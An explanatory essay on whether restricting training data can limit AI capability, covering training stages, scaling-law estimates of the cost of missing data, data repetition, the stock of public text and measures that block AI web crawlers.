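# Whether Training Data Can Be Restricted to Control AI Capability

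## Training data and what makes an input controllable

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Almost all the knowledge in a model comes from its training data, which consists of the text, images, recordings and worked tasks that a developer feeds to an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters. A restriction on training data is a law, contract or technical barrier that limits what data a developer may use. Many parties now try to impose such restrictions. Website owners block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk. Publishers sue AI companies or sell them licences, AI companies forbid customers to train rival models on their products' answers, and governments limit transfers of their citizens' records abroad.

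Some of these parties only want payment or privacy. Others hope data can serve as a control point, an input to AI development that someone can withhold and whose absence noticeably lowers or delays capability. US export policy already uses advanced computer chips this way. Whether data can serve the same purpose depends heavily on the kind of data, because developers use several kinds, at different stages and from very different sources.

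### How developers train a language model

Training starts with pretraining. The developer gathers a huge body of text and splits it into tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The model predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of these predictions, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and some ability to reason, but not yet the habit of answering. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model (the product of pretraining alone) continuing the text of an instruction instead of responding to it.

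Post-training teaches a model to answer requests and adds a good deal of skill. The model first imitates example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Developers then use preference data, which are records of which of several answers a person judged better. They train a second model, the reward model, on thousands of these rankings, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Finally, the language model practises on tasks that are graded automatically. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes graders that compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run a program against test cases and give a reward only if it passes every one. A set of tasks with its grader is called a training environment.

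Few companies disclose how much data they use in each stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does so for its open model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at another 45 billion tokens, under 1 percent of the pretraining volume. Yet post-training took about 9 of the 56 days needed to train the larger model on a cluster of 1,024 chips. The volume of data in a stage is therefore a poor guide to how much effort the stage takes, and probably also to which data a developer would miss most.

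The best public source on commercial models' training data is the summary that the European Union's AI Act requires. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, each report more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. The two models' data sources fall into similar groups.

- Web text is mostly pretraining material. Both companies use Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and both run crawlers of their own.
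- Licensed and private collections also go largely into pretraining. OpenAI gets unpublished archives and metadata from partners, and Anthropic adds text from physical documents that it has acquired.
- Human ratings and expert work belong to post-training. OpenAI had experienced professionals create data that represents real knowledge work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models mentions workers who choose between answers and try to provoke bad ones. Both companies also train on some of their users' conversations.
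- Model outputs, or synthetic data, can enter at any stage. OpenAI wrote some of GPT-6 Astra's training data with three earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and uses specialised models where human data is scarce.

### What a restriction is for

People restrict data for at least three reasons, and a measure that succeeds for one can fail completely for another. In *How to Leverage Data as an AI Chokepoint*, the blogger guywj complains that national AI strategies urge governments to "leverage data" without stating what they want in return. Proposals to withhold data are vague in the same way.

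If the aim is to slow a rival, a restriction that can be evaded may still be worth having, provided that evading it takes the rival some months and the party imposing it loses less time. It is worth little if the rival can buy a replacement within a week.

Keeping one dangerous skill, such as pathogen design, out of models requires meeting a much stricter standard. Delay helps, but a single capable model with the skill, released for anyone to download, can undo the work of every developer who complied. Even small amounts of relevant data left after filtering matter, because models tend to memorise the unusual items in their training data. Two recent surveys are cautiously favourable about filtering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*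 (2026) cites emerging evidence that models can robustly lack knowledge in complex fields such as science and engineering. Both add that nobody fully understands how a dataset's contents give rise to abilities.

Restricting data to protect its owners, or the people it describes, is a separate aim that doesn't depend on the model's capability. If a developer replaces a novelist's books with licensed fiction and ends up with an equally good model, the novelist still gets the protection the law promised, even though the restriction has done nothing for a government that hoped to hold the developer back.

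### Five tests

The same five questions apply to any proposed restriction, although their weight varies with the aim.

Restricting data can limit a capability only if the capability depends on that data. Most single documents matter little to a general model, and the effect of losing a large corpus can be estimated with scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's performance to its data and computing power. Occasionally, one collection is decisive. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, relied on the Protein Data Bank, a collection of carefully labelled structures built by scientists around the world.

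The Protein Data Bank is also open to everybody, so dependence on it gives nobody any power. Control therefore also requires being able to keep others away from the data. guywj sees a trade-off here, because scientists will contribute to such a collection only if it stays open, and the most useful collections are international. Exclusion also fails when no one controls the whole supply. Industrial sensor readings may be valuable and private, but thousands of firms hold them, and no single firm can set terms for the rest.

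Another test is substitution, which means reaching the same capability with other data, more computing power or better methods. This is the hardest test to judge in advance because it depends on the ingenuity and budget of whoever faces the restriction. Substitution can also happen after training, when a user pastes a withheld document into a prompt or connects the model to a database that contains it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) lists three ways a system can improve while its base model stays the same, none of which a rule about training data would restrict: more computation at the time of use, better surrounding software, and access to restricted assets.

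Technical checks for a breach exist, such as marker strings that a publisher plants in its documents, but disclosure has so far done little to help detect one. When the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reviewed the published summaries of training data in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. None of the summaries named any of the data sources then at issue in lawsuits. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published the following month, names a single public dataset, Common Crawl, and an author who reads it cannot tell whether a particular book is in the training data.

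How long a restriction holds depends mostly on whether the data is a stock or a flow. A stock is a dataset that its owner hands over once. A country that gives an AI company its genomic database gets only what it negotiated by the day of transfer. After the training run, the knowledge is in the model's parameters and the country has nothing left to withhold. A flow is a dataset that the user must keep coming back for. Ukraine lets US partners train on millions of drone combat videos, but it streams the footage instead of handing over copies. Those partners need new footage because electronic warfare changes so fast that a model trained on 2023 footage is noticeably less useful in 2025 conditions. One centre in the defence ministry can revise or revoke the terms.

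Constantly renewed data gives its owner lasting control only if the model gets worse without the updates. Britain's National Health Service adds to its records every day, but guywj thinks a single bulk training run on them would give a leading AI company so much that losing the updates might not matter for years. For this reason, guywj considers pretraining the worst stage at which to bargain with data, and prefers arrangements in which the model consults a live database for every query while the owner keeps custody of the data.

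### Data compared with computing power

Similar tests appeared earlier in the debate about chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that governments should govern AI through computing power ("compute") because it has four properties that other inputs lack. The paper also scored data on these properties.

| Property | Compute | Data |
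|---|---|---|
| Detectable: outsiders can see who has it | High | Low |
| Excludable: a holder can keep others from using it | High | Medium |
| Quantifiable: a regulator can measure it and set thresholds | High | Medium |
| Concentrated supply: few producers | High | Low |

Compute received its scores because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 top chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a chip that one user is running is unavailable to others. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) made the same case a year later, arguing that international rules could concentrate on five to ten companies because the infrastructure is so large and expensive. A dataset, by contrast, fits on hard drives, and anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on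 at almost no cost, even after the original host has taken it down. Sastry and colleagues point to the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm, which was also pure information. They also worry that rules about information mostly burden domestic and law-abiding developers.

The comparison is weak because it gives all data a single score. Common Crawl and an unpublished set of expert-written tasks differ greatly in how easily they can be controlled. Anyone can download Common Crawl, while the expert-written tasks may exist only on the servers of the vendor and a few customers. Sastry and colleagues note that owners can keep data private until they publish it. The "medium" score for excludability is best read as an average over very different materials, and anyone designing a restriction needs the score for the particular kind of data. Measurement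 has a similar problem, because tokens are easy to count but the count does not show what a model would learn from them.

Controlling AI through compute has critics too. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6-fold a year. In the paper's model, the gap in prediction error first widens and then shrinks, because returns to extra compute diminish while both developers benefit from better chips and algorithms. If that is right, limits on compute become less effective over time. But the result assumes that both developers train on the same fixed distribution of human text, and Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson are unsure it holds once models learn from reinforcement learning and their own synthetic data. Leading developers now do a lot of both, so the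 result is a weak reason to restrict data instead of chips.

### The case for governing data anyway

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) argues for controlling data but accepts nearly all the objections others have raised. Data is non-rival, meaning that one developer's use does not reduce what is left for others. Once it is online, it is hard to keep people from accessing it, and anyone can copy it without loss. It is also easy to move undetected and easy to poison, because an attacker can plant harmful material on sites that crawlers visit.

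Hausenloy and colleagues still think training data is worth governing, chiefly because of its content. Limits on chips restrict harmless and dangerous uses alike, and tests of a finished model come after it has already learned dangerous capabilities. Removing harmful material before training addresses the source of those capabilities, and regulators can act on the sites that publish the material, the vendors that sell it, and the developers that train on it. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect a shortage of data to create natural control points, because developers' need for data grows roughly in step with their computing power, while the supply of public human text is estimated to run out between 2026 and 2032.

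The argument from content is stronger than the argument from scarcity. Scarce data gives control only to whoever holds it, and developers copied much of the public web long ago. The three authors also judged in 2024 that synthetic data was not yet a viable alternative to human data, though they warned that it might one day let developers produce training material without regulators seeing it. Two years later, OpenAI was training a leading model partly on the output of its own earlier models. The policies the three authors propose depend less on scarcity. They would start with marker strings in hazardous documents, followed by identity checks on data vendors' customers and compulsory reporting of datasets to a government auditor. Mandatory filtering and security rules would be added only if necessary.

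*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) criticizes rules that single out models by size or training computation. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, while a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26. Such thresholds also become outdated as models get more efficient. In less than a year, image classifiers rose from 81.8 to 84.4 percent accuracy on a standard test while the computation they required fell by 42 percent. Small models can also beat large ones. On a test of outlining objects in photographs, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7, compared with 73.4 for one with 3 billion. The paper therefore proposes that regulators look at the data along with the model. Laws on personal information, child abuse imagery and classified documents already define much of what should be kept out of the data, and a model that never sees a social security number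 is very unlikely to reveal it.

The photograph test shows that size does not settle capability. But because the two models differ in design as well as in data, it does not show that a regulator could have prevented the skill by withholding a dataset, which Gupta and colleagues need for their argument. A bigger problem is their own distinction between retrieval, where a model returns something it has seen, and derivation, where it combines harmless pieces into something sensitive. Removing documents works well against retrieval but may not work at all against derivation, because every piece is harmless by itself, and Anthropic for one reports that its models of September 2026 are better at novel scientific reasoning than their predecessors. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their case would fail if models could reason without having memorised information, or if methods could shrink a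 dataset to a few examples and still teach the same skill.

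## Estimating what a missing dataset would cost a developer

Anyone who proposes to withhold a dataset needs to estimate how much worse off the developer would be without it. This takes four steps.

1. Name the capability. Slowing a rival's models in general and keeping one skill out of every model call for different measurements, so the proposal should state a task and a level of performance.
2. Measure how the capability depends on the data. For general ability and very large volumes of text, a scaling law gives a first answer. For a particular skill, someone has to train models with and without the data.
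3. Price the substitutes. The developer can read the remaining text several times, build a larger model, train more carefully, or buy other data. The cheapest option that works sets the price.
4. Convert whatever loss remains into delay or money.

A quick check of two conditions can make a detailed estimate unnecessary. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecast by a research group that tracks AI trends, suggests that specialist data are likely to be crucial when a model can't learn the same thing from other data and when collecting them takes special knowledge, skills or equipment. Protein structures meet both conditions, while most web text meets neither.

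### A worked example with the Chinchilla law

Scaling laws describe a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. The best-known law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which takes its name from their model Chinchilla, is

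L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model that is too small, and B/D^b is the penalty for too little data. Researchers find the five constants by training many small models and fitting the curve to their losses.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, released in 2024, has roughly 70 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. If a restriction removed half the text for a model of this size, the published constants imply that the data penalty would rise from 0.084 to 0.102, increasing the loss by 0.018. The model would then give the correct next token about 1.8 percent less probability on (geometric) average. The developer could offset this by using about 2.04 times as many parameters, which would reduce the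 model-size penalty by the same amount. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so doubling the parameters and halving the tokens would leave it almost unchanged.

The estimate depends heavily on the scaling law's constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart and refitted the law. They found that Hoffmann's team had rounded the data exponent too coarsely and that its fitting program had stopped before reaching the best values.

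| Constants | E | A | a | B | b | Rise in loss | Parameters needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 | 0.018 | × 2.04 | +2% |
| Published, unrounded | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.016 | × 1.83 | −8% |
| Refitted | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.009 | × 1.41 | −30% |

With the refitted constants, the harm is half as large, and compensating with a larger model reduces the compute needed for training. This is possible because the original model was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter, when around 20 would have made the best use of its training compute. Developers overtrain in this way because a smaller model costs less to run. The larger model would need 1.4 to 2 times as much computation for every answer. Epoch AI estimates that running models already takes 60 to 80 percent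 of the large developers' compute, so for a popular product this increase would matter far more than a 2 percent change in training compute.

Even the refitted numbers require a long extrapolation. Hoffmann's team trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and the example uses thirty times the upper figure. *Skaling* (2026) tested how well the Chinchilla formula predicts runs outside the range used to fit it. On one large collection of runs, the error was about three times as large far outside that range as inside it. A newer formula more than halved the error when only the amount of data grew, but was hardly any better when model size and data were both far beyond the range. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how quite different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. I would trust the example's order of magnitude but not its second digit.

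### Reading the same text again

A developer who loses half its text can keep the amount of training the same by going through the remainder twice. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how well repeated text substitutes for new text. They trained more than 400 models of up to 8.7 billion parameters, varying the amount of distinct text and the number of passes over it. Their largest model, trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. After about 16 passes, further repetition had very little benefit.

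They replaced D in the Chinchilla law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, R the number of passes after the first, and R* a fitted constant of about 15. In the worked example, two passes over 7.5 trillion tokens are equivalent to 14.8 trillion fresh ones. Repeating the data reduces the rise in loss from 0.018 to 0.0004, with the same model size and training compute as in the original plan. Repetition is therefore a much better remedy than doubling the model, and any estimate that omits it greatly exaggerates the effect of restricting bulk text.

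A known flaw of the formula is that it allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. In practice, a model that sees the same text too often overfits, meaning it starts to memorise that text and gets worse on new text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this to the Chinchilla law, based on training hundreds of models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats (R) and with the size of the model relative to its distinct text (N/U). With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed compute budget, the older repetition formula gave an optimum of 950 million parameters and seven passes. The new one gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and that model predicted text clearly better. The worked example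 has over 100 distinct tokens for every parameter, so the penalty for one extra pass is probably small.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a developer could do with unlimited computing power but a fixed dataset, in their case 200 million tokens of web text. The usual recipe of more passes and more parameters soon overfitted, so they strengthened weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match the limit of this combined method. That limit is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the factor was still 3.75. The final model need not take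 much computing power to run, because a single small model trained partly on the output of eight others kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging.

Kim and colleagues found similar gains on datasets of up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect them to persist beyond that size, though a frontier dataset is thousands of times larger. A developer with the full dataset can use the same methods, so the methods may help a restricted developer reach a fixed level of capability without closing its gap with an unrestricted rival.

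Researchers are now trying to use such findings to calculate how much fresh data a substitute can replace. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a function that converts each repeated or paraphrased token into a fraction of a fresh one, which a developer would need to estimate the cost of substitutes. In post-training, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that many passes over a small set of long worked solutions can work better than one pass over a larger set, for the same number of training steps.

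### From loss to delay and money

A 0.018 increase in loss is hard for a policymaker to interpret. It can be expressed as a delay by estimating how much less compute would have produced an equally poor model, and then how long progress would take to make up the difference. Gundlach and colleagues model loss as 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155), where C is training compute. They assume that better hardware lets a fixed budget buy 1.4 times as much computation each year, and that better algorithms multiply the effect of that computation by another 2.8. Together, these gains increase effective compute about 3.9-fold a year.

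On this curve, a rise of 0.018 is equivalent to losing half the training compute, or about six months of progress. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the lag is about three months. The table uses the published constants to apply the same conversion to cases where more data is missing. In the right-hand columns, the developer repeats the remaining text until the model has trained on 15 trillion tokens.

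| Distinct text left | Rise in loss, read once | Lag | Rise in loss, repeated | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 trillion tokens (half) | 0.018 | 6 months | 0.0004 | 4 days |
| 1.5 trillion (a tenth) | 0.076 | 23 months | 0.006 | 2 months |
| 0.15 trillion (a hundredth) | 0.221 | 4 years | 0.056 | 18 months |

These lags are rough estimates because they combine formulas fitted to different experiments. The last row understates the developer's delay because it involves 100 passes over the data and ignores overfitting. Still, removing half of a large, varied body of text barely delays the developer, and removing nine tenths causes a delay of a few months at most. Only a restriction that leaves very little text causes a long delay.

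A rich developer can also make up the lag by spending more on chips. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so doubling it would be a serious expense, while an extra 2 percent would cost a few million. Commissioning new text is the least attractive option. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Will we run out of data?* that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, replacing the missing 7.5 trillion tokens would take about 800,000 people a full year and cost tens of billions.

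The conversion assumes that progress is just as fast without the missing data, which may be wrong. OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* reposts a small-scale study of open training recipes from 2019 to 2025 that attributes most of the improvement to data. If that holds for large models, some of the yearly gain attributed to algorithms comes from better datasets, and a developer without them would catch up more slowly.

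### How much public text there is

The price of a substitute also depends on how much other text is available. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web indexed by search engines contains 510 trillion tokens, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They multiply about 250 billion pages in Google's index by 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, count one token for every four bytes, and allow for uncertainty in each figure. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion tokens.

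Much web text is junk or duplication. The paper assumes that developers can use 10 to 40 percent of deduplicated web text without hurting performance, and that training on it repeatedly multiplies its value by three to five. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revised paper, estimates the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that a single training run will use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Heavy overtraining would make the date earlier.

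The first version of the forecast, in 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It counted only about 10 trillion tokens because the researchers assumed that about half of good training data had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold. The finding that models can be trained on the same text more than once raised it by another factor of two to five. Both increases came from better methods rather than new writing, so further improvements could weaken a restriction that relies on scarcity.

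In its 2025 forecast, Epoch AI kept the range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens and still thought that human text might run out before 2030. It did not expect data as a whole to run out, because developers can also use images, video and model-written text. Training datasets had been growing 2.7-fold a year, and at that pace even a large new source would not last long. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that adding the contents of private platforms and messaging apps would delay exhaustion by only about a year and a half.

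These estimates count the text that exists, whether or not anyone may lawfully use it, so they are right for a developer who ignores restrictions but too high for one who obeys them. Outsiders also cannot tell how close developers are to the limit, because the EU summaries give only a lower bound on the amount of text used.

### Removing a subject instead of a volume

Everything so far treats all tokens as equally useful. That is reasonable when a restriction removes a random half of the web, but badly wrong when it removes all of chemistry. Gupta and colleagues give the extreme example of a model with trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about chemical weapons. Such a model could still have a very low loss on Shakespeare.

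Average loss hides such gaps even in an ordinary model. Suppose chemistry makes up one in a thousand test tokens, and removing it from training raises the loss on those tokens by a full point, which is a very large increase. The average loss rises by 0.001, far less than the 0.018 from halving the dataset, even though the model has lost much of its ability in chemistry.

A developer can estimate the effect of a missing dataset by ablation, which means training otherwise identical models with and without the data and testing both on the capability in question. This works for a hazardous subject or a publisher's archive. Models trained only on permitted text come close to a full-scale version of the test. Testers should replace the removed data with other text so that both models train on the same number of tokens. Otherwise the result mixes the effect of losing that particular data with the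 effect of having less text.

The effect of a missing dataset can depend heavily on what replaces it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on mixtures of English text and Python code, using five models for each mixture to average out chance. Adding code could double the effective amount of data, even on tests that involved only natural language. Anyone restricting prose would therefore have to account for code as a partial substitute.

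Repeated runs are essential when the effect is small, because a difference between two single runs could easily be noise. Kim and colleagues found that changing only the random starting conditions moved their estimates of the best achievable loss by up to 0.02, which is more than the effect in the worked example.

The mathematics experiment shows why an ablation also needs a version that replaces the missing dataset with the best available substitute. The researchers continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematical web text and averaged its accuracy over three tests.

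| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No added mathematics | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, standard settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, repeated, with better settings | 35.8% |
| The same, eight models averaged | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, standard settings | 39.2% |

In a plain ablation, which compares the two runs with standard settings, losing about 95 percent of the data lowers the score by 8.6 points. Better training cuts the gap to 3.4 points, and averaging eight models eliminates it but takes eight times the compute of running one. The other 69 billion tokens may still be valuable, because Kim and colleagues did not report the improved methods on the full dataset, where they might have raised the score as well. The experiment shows that a determined developer can match a particular level of performance with far less data, but not how far ahead a rival with all the data could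 get.

Most people run ablations on small models because of the cost, and the results may not carry over to large ones. A small model may fail a hard test whether or not it was trained on the data, so removing the data appears to make no difference. Kim and colleagues chose their general benchmarks partly because models of that size could show a difference on them. Small models can also overstate the effect of removing data, since a larger model may infer from general science what a small one can only learn from specialised documents.

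A small test run can understate the effect of a restriction because it repeats the remaining data less than a full run would. Suppose a developer still has 10 billion tokens from a restricted field and wants them to make up 2 percent of the training mix. A test run of 100 billion tokens needs only 2 billion of them and repeats nothing. A full run of 15 trillion needs 300 billion, or 30 passes, well beyond the point where repetition stops helping. Larger models also overfit sooner on the same amount of text, as Lovelace and colleagues showed. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) covers how to choose the number of passes as models grow. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) offers a scaling law for mixtures of scarce and unlimited data, a case it describes as under-explored.

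A practical approach is to run the ablation at three or four model sizes, with the same number of passes over the data as in the planned full run, and check whether the gap widens or narrows as models grow. A steadily narrowing gap suggests that the restriction will matter least for the most capable developers.

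## Closing the public web to AI crawlers

Public web pages supply most of the text for pretraining. Since 2023 many site owners have tried to stop AI companies from copying their pages, with measures that range from asking crawlers to stay away to requiring a login. By the estimates in the previous section, losing even half of a very large body of text would barely delay a developer. Closing the web can therefore limit capability only if it removes nearly all of the text, or the sites that hold most of what is known about some subject.

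### How crawls become training data

A crawler downloads a page, follows the links on it and repeats the process. Developers can skip this work by using Common Crawl's archive, which goes back to 2008 but holds only a sample of the web. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) reports that the crawls of July to September 2026 included about 13 percent of registered German domains and 24 percent of Slovak ones.

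Raw pages make poor training text. Turning them into a web corpus usually takes four steps, though the order varies.

1. Text extraction strips out menus, advertisements and page code.
2. Language identification sorts the pages by language.
3. Deduplication removes pages or passages that occur many times, such as legal notices and syndicated articles.
4. Quality filtering discards spam and gibberish, using fixed rules or a small model trained to recognise useful pages.

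C4, which Google researchers built in 2019, comes from a single month's crawl and has roughly 156 billion tokens of English. Its crude filtering rules dropped every line that did not end in a punctuation mark and every page with a curly bracket, which removed most programming code. FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, draws on 96 crawls and has about 15 trillion tokens. For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, a language model graded sample pages for educational value, and a small classifier trained on those grades selected 1.3 trillion tokens. FineWeb2 extends the approach to more than 1,000 languages.

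Anyone can download these corpora. A publisher that blocks Common Crawl today keeps its new pages out of future crawls, but its old pages stay in the archive, in the corpora made from it and on private disks. Common Crawl follows only the rules a site has at the time of crawling. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) therefore removed from FineWeb-Edu every page whose site, as of January 2025, barred the AI crawlers on the paper's list. This took out 8 percent of the tokens. A developer who skips this step can still train on all of them. A court can order one company to delete its copies, but the order does not bind others who hold the same data.

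### Requests that a crawler can ignore

Robots.txt is a file, kept at a fixed address on a website, that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. To keep text out of OpenAI's models, a site's owner names the company's training crawler, GPTBot, in the file and disallows the whole site. The format dates from 1994. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a stronger protocol, points out that robots.txt includes no enforcement. The server still sends a page to any crawler that requests it, including those the file disallows.

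Newer signals let site owners express their wishes more precisely, but crawlers can ignore them as easily as the older ones. In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other firms' websites, introduced a line for robots.txt that owners can use to allow search but refuse training. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that publishers and web companies launched the same year, lets an owner attach licence terms, such as a price per crawl or per use in an answer.

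The large companies' training crawlers mostly obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) monitored the crawlers that visited a set of test sites. Seven, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot, obeyed the file, while ByteDance's Bytespider fetched it and ignored it. Smaller operators were much worse, and 20 of 23 third-party crawlers never fetched the file. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), Kim, Bock and colleagues tracked 130 self-declared bots in their institution's web logs for 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey stricter rules, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

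More recent figures look worse, but they mostly concern bots that fetch pages to answer users' questions rather than to collect training data. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13 percent of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, using later TollBit data, puts the share at 30 percent by the fourth quarter. TollBit sells paywalls for bots, so it benefits from alarm about them. Over the same half year, visits by training crawlers fell by about 15 percent, while visits by bots answering users' questions rose by about 33 percent.

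Some operators openly exempt these page fetchers from robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation states that the file may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect it. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15 percent of identified AI page fetchers reached disallowed pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. This figure matters to publishers who want visitors or payment, but it is weak evidence of how often training crawlers break the rules.

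Terms of service go further than robots.txt because they can create a contract. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a company with assets and a reputation to protect, although the terms' legal force varies between countries. But a developer that takes text from someone else's crawl may never have agreed to the terms. Robots.txt has the same gap because, as *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, observes, it addresses only direct scraping.

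### Blocking, payment and logins

A network block is stronger because the server refuses to send the page. Cloudflare can do this on a large scale, since more than 20 percent of web domains sit behind its network. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) announced that the company would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid. Under its Pay Per Crawl system, a crawler that requests a page is sent a price and gets the page only if it pays. Since June 2026, site owners have been able to vary the price by request or leave some pages free, according to Cloudflare (2026). Cloudflare has since begun to base publishers' payments on how often AI products use an item, because, as TechCentral.ie (2026) notes, an AI company can crawl an item once and use it a thousand times.

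Crawlers that serve both search and training are harder for sites to block. A site that blocks Google's crawler disappears from Google's search results, which few publishers can do without. In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, announced separate Cloudflare controls for search, training and bots acting for a user. They planned to block mixed-purpose crawlers, including Google's, on any site that refused training.

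When the new rules took effect in September, Cloudflare offered a softer option that lets site owners disallow training and stay in search. *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) presents this as a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Google and Apple honour the choice, but *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) reported that Bing's support for it in robots.txt was still pending. Site owners who choose this option again rely on a promise from these companies instead of a network block. Google, for example, still copies the page, and the owner trusts it not to use the copy for training.

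Blocking also requires recognising the crawler. Some scrapers identify themselves as ordinary browsers, and most sites are poorly prepared to detect them. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that about 65 percent let all ten through and only 2.4 percent had full protection.

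Even a perfect block on AI crawlers does little to keep a page out of chatbot answers if a search engine has already indexed it. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 20 websites that showed different invented facts to each visiting crawler. They asked 18 chatbots about the sites, so that a fact in an answer revealed which crawler had supplied it. Many chatbots repeated facts that the sites had shown only to a search engine's crawler. Changing robots.txt or taking a site offline did little to keep indexed content out of answers. The experiment tested live search, not training, but it means that a model trained without a page can often still use it through search.

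A login is the strongest of these barriers. An ordinary crawler can reach only the login page, and the owner can limit how much each account reads or close accounts that copy in bulk. Search engines cannot index the hidden pages either, which is a serious drawback for a site that depends on visitors. DataDome counted eight times as many AI bot requests to login pages as six months earlier, though a bot that requests a login page may not get past it.

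### How much of the web has closed

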